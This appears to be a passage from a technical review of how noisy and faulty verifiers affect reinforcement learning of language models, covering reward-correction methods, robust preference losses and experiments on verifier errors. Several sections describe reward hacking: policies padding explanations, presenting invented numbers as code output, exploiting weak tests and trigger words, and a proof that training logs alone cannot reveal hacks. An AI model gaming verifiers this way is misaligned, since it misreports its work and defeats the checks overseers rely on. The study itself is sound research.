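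Gupta and Joshi also raise the possibility that some of the damage the correction repaired came from the training setup. The main runs did not use clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues report that the correction still helps when clipping is on.

### The forward correction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a backward correction and a forward one that needs only ρ₋. For each sampled response, moving the policy's weights in a certain direction makes that response more likely. The update adds up these directions, each multiplied by a number, normally the reward or the advantage. The forward correction chooses that number so that the average update points the same way as it would with clean rewards.

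Multiplying by ρ₋ for an accepted response and by ρ₋ − 1 for a rejected one achieves this. With the earlier error rates, these weights are +0.3 and −0.7. Correct responses then average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. These averages differ by J = 0.6, so on average the update points in the same direction as the clean update and is 60% as large. The false-positive rate affects only the update's size, so the developer does not need to know it. The method also avoids dividing by J, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

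Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₋ during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and rejects 600. The language model rechecks 60 of the rejected responses and finds 12 correct, or 20%, which implies that about 120 of the 600 are correct. If the 400 accepted responses are all correct, there are 520 correct responses in total, and ρ₋ is 120/520, or 23%. This calculation suits answer matchers because they seldom accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

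Gupta and Joshi also report that rechecking about 10% of rejections raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with added false negatives that depended on an answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over the plain rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also did harm outside mathematics, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a test of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

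### A learning rate in disguise

Both corrections face a simple objection. A verdict takes only two values, so any rule that assigns one number to acceptance and another to rejection just shifts and rescales the original reward. The shift has no effect on the average update, and subtracting the group mean removes it entirely, so only the rescaling remains. With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of flip rates, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J.

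*SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for social interaction, notes that in general, changing the learning rate can replace a positive rescaling of the whole gradient. At J = 0.6, a developer could therefore skip the correction and raise the learning rate by two-thirds. El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis supports this, since they prove that an error in the estimated flip rates also amounts to a change of scale. If noise with a positive J affects only the speed of learning, as Rad and colleagues argue for training without a KL penalty, a perfect correction would only make training faster.

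The objection needs qualifying when training includes a KL penalty. Dividing the rewards by J strengthens them relative to the penalty, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, whereas a higher learning rate strengthens both equally. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy when the penalty is fixed. The correction removes this loss, but so would multiplying the penalty's coefficient by J and raising the learning rate.

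The other qualification is that the factor varies between prompts in ordinary GRPO. In the running example, the variance-adjusted correction multiplies advantages by 2.0 on prompts that the policy gets right 10% of the time, by 1.6 at 50% and by 2.7 at 90%, so no single learning rate can reproduce its effect. It is unknown whether this reweighting accounts for any of the reported gains. The main experiments compare corrected runs with uncorrected and clean ones. A better comparison would be an uncorrected run with its learning rate and KL penalty tuned for the noise.

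### Robust losses for preference labels

For preferences, the correction does more than rescale. DPO implicitly scores each response by how much the policy has raised that response's probability above its starting value. Let m be the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. The loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), and reversing the label changes it to ℓ(−m).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips with the same probability ε, below one half. They look for a loss on the noisy labels whose average equals the clean loss. Their solution is

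ℓ_robust(m) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check the correction, suppose ℓ(m) is the loss on the true label. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise it is flipped, which changes the sign of m. Averaging the corrected loss over both cases gives ℓ(m) a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1, and the two terms in ℓ(−m) cancel. The denominator is J again, because equal error rates give J = 1 − ε − ε. The subtraction in the numerator removes the bias, and the denominator only sets the scale.

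Practitioners first tried label smoothing, whose loss, (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m), looks similar to the robust loss but adds the second term instead of subtracting it. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the robust loss simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε) and the smoothed loss to ℓ(m) + εm. Compared with DPO, the robust loss therefore encourages wider margins, while smoothing discourages them.

| Loss | Fitted share for the short answer | Score gap |
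|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Robust DPO | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Clean labels | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Smoothing makes the policy more cautious, which may prevent it from memorising wrong labels, but smoothing also moves the estimated gap further from the true one. Robust DPO recovers the true gap, given enough data. All three losses rank the short answer first.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε). Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. In their experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, robust DPO withstood added flips better than DPO and label smoothing. The same loss can train a separate reward model.

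The theory assumes the flip rate ε is known, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) instead fits the reward on some comparisons, freezes it, and estimates the flip rate from others. This works only for rates below one half, since a rate of 30% produces the same labels as a rate of 70% with every true preference reversed. Pan and colleagues warn that such estimates can be brittle for reward models because the noise is hard to identify in high-dimensional data.

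### One flip rate for each comparison

A single ε treats a careless click and a difficult judgement alike. The loss that Xu and colleagues published in December 2025 gives every comparison its own flip probability ε(x). A logistic regression predicts it from the responses' lengths, from how improbable the model finds the text, and from the implicit scores. If p = σ(m) is the policy's probability for the recorded label, the loss is

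−log[(1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x)(1 − p)].

The gradient is the DPO gradient multiplied by (1 − 2ε(x))p / [(1 − 2ε(x))p + ε(x)], where p is the probability the policy gives to the label. At ε(x) = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.73 when p = 0.9 and 0.23 when p = 0.1, so labels that contradict the policy lose most of their influence. At ε(x) = 0.5 the multiplier is zero, and above that it is negative, so training favours the response that the label marks as worse. Since networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, training starts with a warm-up and then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy.

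Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (October 2026) do not use features in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They give each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means trusting the label, 0.5 means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the fitted model clearly contradicts the label. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it beat a model trained with DPO on clean labels. Their method only matched the strongest recent alternative.

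Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on all such methods. Even if the true scores are known and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the best possible guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true score gap. At a gap of 1.39, this error rate is 20%, because one in five careful raters would honestly give the minority answer. Finding every flip in a dataset of 60,000 comparisons would require gaps of about 11 points.

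Detection of flipped labels is useful but far from exact. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which mixes each label with its reverse according to an estimated flip probability, reports a test with 20% of labels flipped. The average estimate was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen intact one 73% of the time.

### Errors that do not average out

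If the earlier verifier with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3 always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the backward correction gives that answer 1.5 on every attempt, the same as an accepted correct answer. A rejected answer gets −0.17, so the correction widens the gap between the two from 1 to 1.67. The average reward over all wrong answers is still 0, as intended, because the −0.17 given to rejected wrong answers offsets the 1.5 given to accepted ones.

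The early-exit bug from the thousand programs shows the same problem. The verifier accepted 200 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so ρ₊ = 0.1 and J = 0.9. After correction, an accepted program gets 1 and a rejected one gets −0.11, and the average over all 1,000 is 0.20, which is the true accuracy. But each early exit still gets the same reward as a working program. With the variance adjustment, its advantage rises from +1.60 to +2.00, so training reinforces the bug more strongly. Remeasuring the error rates as the bug spreads makes this worse, because when ρ₊ reaches 60%, J falls to 0.4 and the reward gap between accepted and rejected programs grows to 2.5. The test-suite errors that Zhang studied are persistent in the same way.

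This casts doubt on how the correction helps with real reward models, because a frozen model also repeats its errors. If the gains El Mansouri and colleagues report are not due to chance, they probably come from the larger reward scale.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. The wrong answers were mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. An earlier experiment with the same labels had found little harm, but 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct or possibly correct, so Zhu and Kang removed them. With all the remaining labels wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points below that of a model trained on clean data, and no better than with a reward for formatting alone.

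Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the labels wrong and gave it the true noise rates, which no developer would have. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently improved on plain GRPO, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data. The true rates are averages over two very different kinds of problem, and one set of weights cannot correct both. The reward needs no correction where the answer key is right and J is close to 1, but it needs its sign reversed where the key is one of the policy's common mistakes and J is negative.

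Zhu and Kang also trained on 600 text-to-SQL questions, of which people had corrected 372. On the uncorrected questions, the forward correction did not reliably help. For GPT-OSS-120B it was significantly worse than plain GRPO, and across models, accuracy with it was 5.1% to 16.3% below that of training on the corrected questions. The comparison covers only Cai and colleagues' forward method, but the argument about averages also applies to the backward one.

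Preference corrections fail in the same way when flips run in one direction. In the earlier example of raters who skim, 32% of all labels were corrupted and the short answer's share fell to 0.48. Robust DPO with the correct overall rate of 32% fits a share of (0.48 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.44. This moves the estimated gap from −0.08 to −0.22, further from the true gap of +1.39. Xu and colleagues' loss can't represent these flips either. Reliability weights may also make the estimate worse. Luo and colleagues' guarantee allows flips that depend on features, but it requires an initial fit that points in the right direction. Here the initial fit favours length, so the careful raters' labels are the ones that look suspicious.

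In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME, a leading method for detecting and discarding wrong preference labels, on simulated robot tasks such as making a walker move. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either uniformly or according to features of the two movements being compared. RIME's performance dropped sharply in some of the feature-dependent settings, and methods with no noise handling beat it in most of them. One kind of noise flipped the labels of pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. A wrong label on such a pair barely contradicts the model's scores, so a filter has little evidence that the label is wrong.

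Feature-dependent noise can be easier to handle than uniform noise. When Li and colleagues flipped labels on the walker task according to differences in joint force, RIME performed better than it did with uniform noise, and its advantage grew with the noise rate. These experiments used small control problems, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

### Matching the correction to the error

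For a verifier, these corrections suit errors that vary from one grading to the next, such as those from a judge that samples its verdict or a test that sometimes times out. Even for these errors, grading several times and taking the majority verdict may work better. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the developer doesn't have to know the error rate to use it. For a learned reward model, the correction should be applied to the preference labels, before training turns them into a fixed function.

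| Method | What it needs | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | ρ₊ and ρ₋ | Verdicts that vary at random | Wrong responses that pass every time |
| Forward correction | ρ₋ | Answer matchers that rarely accept wrong answers | Wrong answer keys |
| Robust DPO | One flip rate ε | Accidental flips in preference labels | Biases that raters share |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | Features that predict flips | Labels that are less reliable on difficult pairs | Flips that favour one kind of response |
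| Reliability weights | A roughly correct first fit | Flips on pairs with a large true gap | Close calls and biases in the first fit |

The forward correction's entry is the least certain. A matcher's rejections depend on notation rather than occurring at random, so a single ρ₋ is too high for some answer formats and too low for others. If the checker always rejects one notation, the correction cannot make using that notation rewarding.

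## How systematic errors affect training

Rescaling rewards cannot fix an error that recurs with a certain kind of response. Training can make such responses more or less common. In controlled experiments, some systematic errors only slowed learning, some stopped it early, and one destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained policies on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they trained with a faulty verifier and measured true accuracy with a perfect one. They set the difficulty so that their two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with correct rewards. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses per problem.

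They then added one kind of error at a time. Some verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers written with a common LaTeX bracket, accepted answers close to the right one, or accepted any response containing a chosen word. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
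| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

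Delay means that accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of that level, and in a collapse it falls. The label "delay" fits OLMo's run with random rejections only loosely, because that run was still 13.5 points behind when training ended. The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

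A plateau begins when the verifier accepts almost everything, which leaves almost no training signal. The policy can still solve problems at that point. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with correct rewards.

The collapse shows that Rad and colleagues' rule about the sign of J does not hold for errors with a trigger. A verifier that makes only false positives has J = 1 − ρ₊, which cannot be negative, yet accuracy fell from about 20% to almost zero.

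Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell in a given interval, ρ₊ mostly stayed below 30% and the error only slowed training. The policy exploited the error more when the interval was near the length that responses reach under a perfect verifier.

### "Certainly" and "python"

Rewarding a word also reinforces whatever tends to accompany it. Under the "Certainly" rule, the policy opened with that word and then did the arithmetic as before, mostly correctly. Under the "python" rule, it wrote code that was never run and presented an arbitrary number as the code's output.

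To measure this association, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t as

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t,

where A*(y) is the advantage that y would have under a perfect verifier. C is positive if responses with the pattern are correct more often than other responses to the same problems. As a rough guide, suppose 20% of a large group is correct. A pattern whose responses are correct 30% of the time then has C = +0.25, and one whose responses are correct 15% of the time has C = −0.13.

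The experiment tested 51 three-token phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, 29 with a positive C and 22 with a negative one. For each phrase, a policy was trained with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
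| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive C led to plateaus even when they were rare at the start, because they spread along with correct solutions. Phrases with a negative C did harm only if they were common at the start. When they weren't, correct responses crowded them out before training could reinforce them much.

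Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a drop in accuracy that follows the product of C and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues did not fit such a formula, and the results for the four phrases don't follow this pattern. The product is −0.008 for "let me verify", which did no visible harm, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which ruined the policy. The two phrases with positive products had moderate losses.

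The last two phrases also show how hard the boundary is to anticipate. Their C values are nearly equal and their frequencies differ by a factor of two, yet one did no harm and the other led to collapse. Frequency may not fully explain the difference, because "Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the collapsed policy repeated the prompt, which is easier than doing arithmetic. All 51 runs used one model, 18 of them stopped before the planned 300 steps, and none tested a truly rare phrase. The triggers were also artificial, and when Zhang trained on MBPP's own leaky tests, the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat.

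Making the trigger work only some of the time doesn't change C, which depends on the true reward, but it does change the outcome. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, the Qwen policy first moved toward collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. This is probably because a policy that writes "python" in every response earns an average of 0.8, so a correct response, which always earns 1, regains a positive advantage.

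### Near misses on one side

Training plateaued with a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted region, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the answer or only below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policy ended up less accurate, especially with OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers are spread up to 5 on either side of the value they center on. If the verifier accepts everything from 90 to 110, a policy centered on 100 always gets its reward, so training gives it no signal to change. If the verifier accepts only the narrower range from 100 to 110, about half of those answers fail. The policy would get more reward if its answers centered on 105, so training pushes it toward a wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues offer a similar explanation,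 that a one-sided region pushes the model to over- or underestimate.

The starting policy also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed even with the symmetric region, at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little training signal for improvement.

### When English answers earn nothing

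In the most extreme test of false negatives, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. At the start ρ₋ was close to 1, yet both models eventually learned the task. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers as non-English.

At first, nearly all correct answers went unrewarded, but the few rewards the policy received were for correct answers. Training therefore reinforced correct arithmetic along with whatever helped answers pass the filter. This worked because the policy could produce some correct answers that passed, and because switching language did not make the arithmetic wrong.

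False negatives can also change the effect of false positives. When Egashira and colleagues combined the English filter with the "Certainly" trigger and gave the filter priority, Qwen again switched to Chinese and stopped writing the English trigger word, and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed under the same verifier, although it had been able to learn with either error alone.

### When accepted errors gain ground

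Egashira and colleagues show which triggers did harm but give no equation for how wrong responses become more common relative to correct ones. Moya and colleagues derive one for a fixed yes-or-no verifier, assuming that it accepts every correct response. They divide responses into correct (G), wrong but accepted (H, for "hacks"), and rejected (N). If p is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, then the average reward is p and true accuracy is p(1 − q).

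Reward can rise during training while accuracy falls, if the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows enough. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction p of answers, a fraction q of those are wrong, and no correct answers are rejected. Accuracy is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% and q rises from 20% to 30%, accuracy improves from 40% to 42%. If q rises to 40% instead, accuracy drops to 36%.

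For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the log-probability of that group fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. Learning to finish within the length limit, for example, might help a shortcut more than a full solution. A negative value means that learning the task favours correct responses over hacks.

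The other term is called hack bias. Hacks make up a share q of the rewarded responses, so they shift the update towards hacking in proportion to q. This term is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself.

The paper's simplest example has one prompt and one response of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so training favors hacks only if q is above one half. The early-exit bug described earlier began at q = 29%, so in this model training would favor correct code over exploiting the bug.

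A language model gives less protection than that because its tasks share weights and one shortcut can work on all of them. For example, 12.8% of OLMo's first responses contained the phrase "reason step by", and about 16% of all first responses were correct. So q was at most about 44%, yet the phrase came to dominate OLMo's responses.

Experiments on small simulated policies matched the theory. When q started at 50%, accuracy declined throughout; at 30%, it rose and then fell; and at 10%, it kept rising over the period tested. Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that made those two easy to copy. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They had first taught the model both to solve the task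 and to copy the hint, so the experiment shows how a model comes to use a shortcut it already knows instead of solving the task, but provides little evidence of how often policies discover one.

### Why the training log cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detection of accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record contains every prompt, response, reward and weight update. The proof compares training runs in two worlds with the same verifier, starting weights and random choices. Every accepted response is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. The policy writes the same first response in both worlds, so the verifier gives it the same reward and the weights change in the same way. Every later step is identical for the same reason. An alarm computed from the record must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither,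 so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted responses are hacks does not help identify which ones. Suppose two worlds have the same accepted responses, some correct and some wrong, but the correct ones in the first world are the wrong ones in the second, and vice versa. The records are again identical, so any guess about whether a particular accepted response is correct will be right in one world and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no update can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without losing correct responses, because an update that suppresses hacks in one world suppresses correct responses in the other. This also applies to updates with a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and its starting point.

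These limits hold even if the verifier rejects some correct responses, because allowing false negatives only adds more possible worlds. The growth condition also still holds when applied to the accepted responses. However, fewer hacks at a steady acceptance rate would no longer guarantee higher accuracy, because the policy may also stop writing correct responses that the verifier rejects.

The proof treats every labelling of accepted responses as possible, but someone who understands the task can rule out most of them. For example, a programmer who reads the early exits will recognise them as wrong. The result means a monitor needs some knowledge of correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. The audits in Moya and colleagues' own correction provide that knowledge.

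### Seven faulty verifiers

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) look for a measurement that can identify a dangerous verifier before training starts. In their task, a model explains why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. Each policy is a list of rules over ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. The exact reward measures how well the features cited in an explanation match those sets, penalising omissions and irrelevant additions.

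Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this reward in seven ways. The outcome-only verifier checks only that the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and the recall-only verifier checks whether the explanation cites the relevant features. Neither penalizes irrelevant features. Of the other four, one misreads features at random, one confuses related features, one uses a policy with a rule missing, and one uses a language model to identify which features the explanation cites.

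They then scored prepared explanations with each verifier. Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the exact score, so a positive gap means the verifier is optimistic. The last column gives the exact reward on unseen policies after 150 steps of training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose reward started at 0.731. Where two numbers appear, they come from two separate runs.

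| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Exact reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random misreading, 15% per feature | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Related features confused | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
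| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features under the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and got a perfect score from the sufficiency verifier. The outcome-only verifier gave no training signal in 137 of 150 steps, because every explanation in the group stated the right decision. The last three verifiers in the table got the level of the reward wrong but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and they did little or no harm.

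Arunkumar and colleagues fit the damage, meaning the exact reward lost relative to training on the exact verifier, as

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which rewards differed within the group. They estimate β at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and conclude that optimism does 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error that reaches the policy. The total damage was about equal, however. Random misreading at 15% cost 0.19 and 0.22 in its two runs, and the sufficiency verifier cost 0.20 and 0.23. The optimistic slope is steeper because the sufficiency verifier did that damage with only 55% to 66% as many useful steps.

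Arunkumar and colleagues made this fit after seeing the 13 runs it covers. They then repeated the experiment in different software, with two base models and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten of these runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. Policies trained with it always padded their outputs. The slope was again steeper for optimistic verifiers, by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5).

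The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs but averaged 0.218 in the original ones, and neither the number of trainable weights nor numerical precision explained the difference. Nine of the replication's preregistered predictions held and six failed. One correct prediction was that a more capable starting model would exploit the verifier more. Better initial training of Phi-3.5-mini raised the damage from 0.017, indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. On 14 real security policies, the measurements before training were similar, but the task was too easy for training to show reliable damage.

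### Can a verifier's record predict the outcome?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that average error rates measured before training cannot predict the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error and its sign as the answer to that result. An initial error rate comes from the policy's first responses, in which the exploit may still be rare. Selection error was instead measured on prepared explanations of six types. In one type, the explanation cited every feature, which is the exploit that the policies later learned. The test could reveal the danger early because its designers had included that exploit. Similarly, a test set for arithmetic would reveal the "python" trigger only if it included code.

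For a yes-or-no verifier and a yes-or-no true reward, selection error also contains no information beyond the error rates. If one draws a correct and a wrong response at random, the chance that the verifier prefers the wrong one, counting ties as half, is

(ρ₊ + ρ₋) / 2 = (1 − J) / 2.

The one-sided region of near misses therefore has a lower selection error than the symmetric one and the same optimistic sign, but it did more damage. Likewise, random false positives and a trigger word with the same initial false-positive rate have the same selection error and sign, whether the word is "Certainly" or "python". The factor u might rank some of these cases correctly, but nobody has measured it for them. Selection error is more useful with graded rewards, such as those for the security explanations.

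Evidence from reward models is also discouraging. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is roughly one minus its selection error. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They then stopped counting misrankings in which the worse response still scored below the policy's current average, because training does not usually reinforce such a response. This raised the correlation in most cases, but it stayed below 0.4.

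A low selection error on well-chosen examples is therefore useful evidence that a graded verifier is safe for a particular task, but it cannot replace knowing what the policy can write. Arunkumar and colleagues nearly make this point when they attribute hacking to optimism about "a behaviour the policy can reach". Conditional advantage and initial frequency directly measure what the policy can reach, but they require correct verdicts on a sample of its responses, which in most applications only people or a more expensive grader could supply.

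### Results that hold for any fixed grader

Most of these experiments used rule-based rewards, but several of the theoretical results, including the argument about identical training records, depend only on the reward being a fixed function of the text. Like a test suite, a learned reward model computes its scores without access to the truth, so its errors cannot be detected from its training record either.

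Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and any fixed reward, learned or rule-based. They prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect training, even when the update includes all possible responses. This supports the view that a loophole matters only if the policy can reach it. However, the guarantee weakens quickly, because how improbable a response must be grows exponentially with the length of training.

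They also prove that a mediocre response can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if it is much more common than the best one. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response, and the best one becomes rarer. An error that gives the mediocre response a low score can therefore speed up learning. In one experiment, a policy had to follow two instructions and earned half the reward for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one, whereas rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both.

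A policy learns slowly from a grader that hardly distinguishes between its responses, however accurate the grader is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this for RLHF, where low variance in the scores makes both the measured and the true reward rise slowly. The outcome-only verifier is the extreme case, since its scores soon had no variance. The same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's responses and similar scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

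The plateau may not occur in the same form with learned reward models. It depends on exact ties, which are common when the reward is 0 or 1 and rare when it is a decimal number. If two responses score 3.70 and 3.71, GRPO gives them advantages of about −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. After a policy has made the large gains in score, training can therefore keep pushing it toward small ones, whether or not they reflect quality.

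## Evidence that policies exploit programmatic verifiers

Researchers deliberately added the trigger words and one-sided tolerances described above to a verifier. The faults in ordinary verifiers are unplanned, and their effect depends on how the policy responds. The policy may only collect rewards for mistakes it was already making. It may find a shortcut the verifier doesn't test for, or it may tamper with the check itself. In the experiments so far, the harm increases in that order.

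### Rewards for mistakes the policy already makes

MBPP's original test suites have about three tests per task and accept many programs that stricter tests reject. In July 2026, Zhang published an experiment on how this affects training, with the main hypotheses and analyses preregistered. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. The "leaky" arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, while the "hardened" arm rewarded programs that passed a separate suite of about 105 generated tests per task. The arms were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then used generated tests to score both arms on 292 new tasks from MBPP and HumanEval.

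The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but on the new tasks it scored only 0.20 points lower than the hardened arm. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set as the limit for negligible harm. That limit was generous, because training improved the model by only about 2 points on average, and even a 0.74-point loss would be about a third of that gain.

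Some of the extra reward went to correct code, since the generated tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the generated tests and found that 47.57% were actually wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input, a difference in convention or a time limit. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the share fell from 68.84% as Zhang revised the rules for excusing a program. When the experiment was repeated with small DeepSeek and Llama models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%, respectively.

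If the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests, a growing share of the rewarded programs would have passed those tests but failed the generated ones. That share was 14.5% early in training and 15.2% late, a difference well within chance. It did not grow in the Llama runs either, and it fell slightly in the DeepSeek runs. Zhang also ran both models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although a rise of four percentage points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

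The mistakes also existed before training. Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and the share of passing programs that failed the generated tests predicted which tasks would later give false rewards (rank correlation 0.80). Most of the 11 recurring wrong outputs Zhang then examined were at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'.

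Zhang therefore describes the effect as selection of existing errors. The weak tests accepted wrong programs that the policy was already writing, and training did not make it write them more often. Within a GRPO group, a wrongly accepted program receives the same reward as a correct one. In about 12% of groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the generated tests, so training sometimes reinforced only suspect code. But exploiting a missing test usually earns reward on only one task, and the 55 wrong programs from the largest single source of errors were all different, so they gave training no common habit to reinforce. The result also fits the simplest model by Moya and colleagues, in which wrong responses become more common only when they make up more than half of the accepted ones. Here they made up at most 15% overall and at most 46% on the tasks with weak tests.

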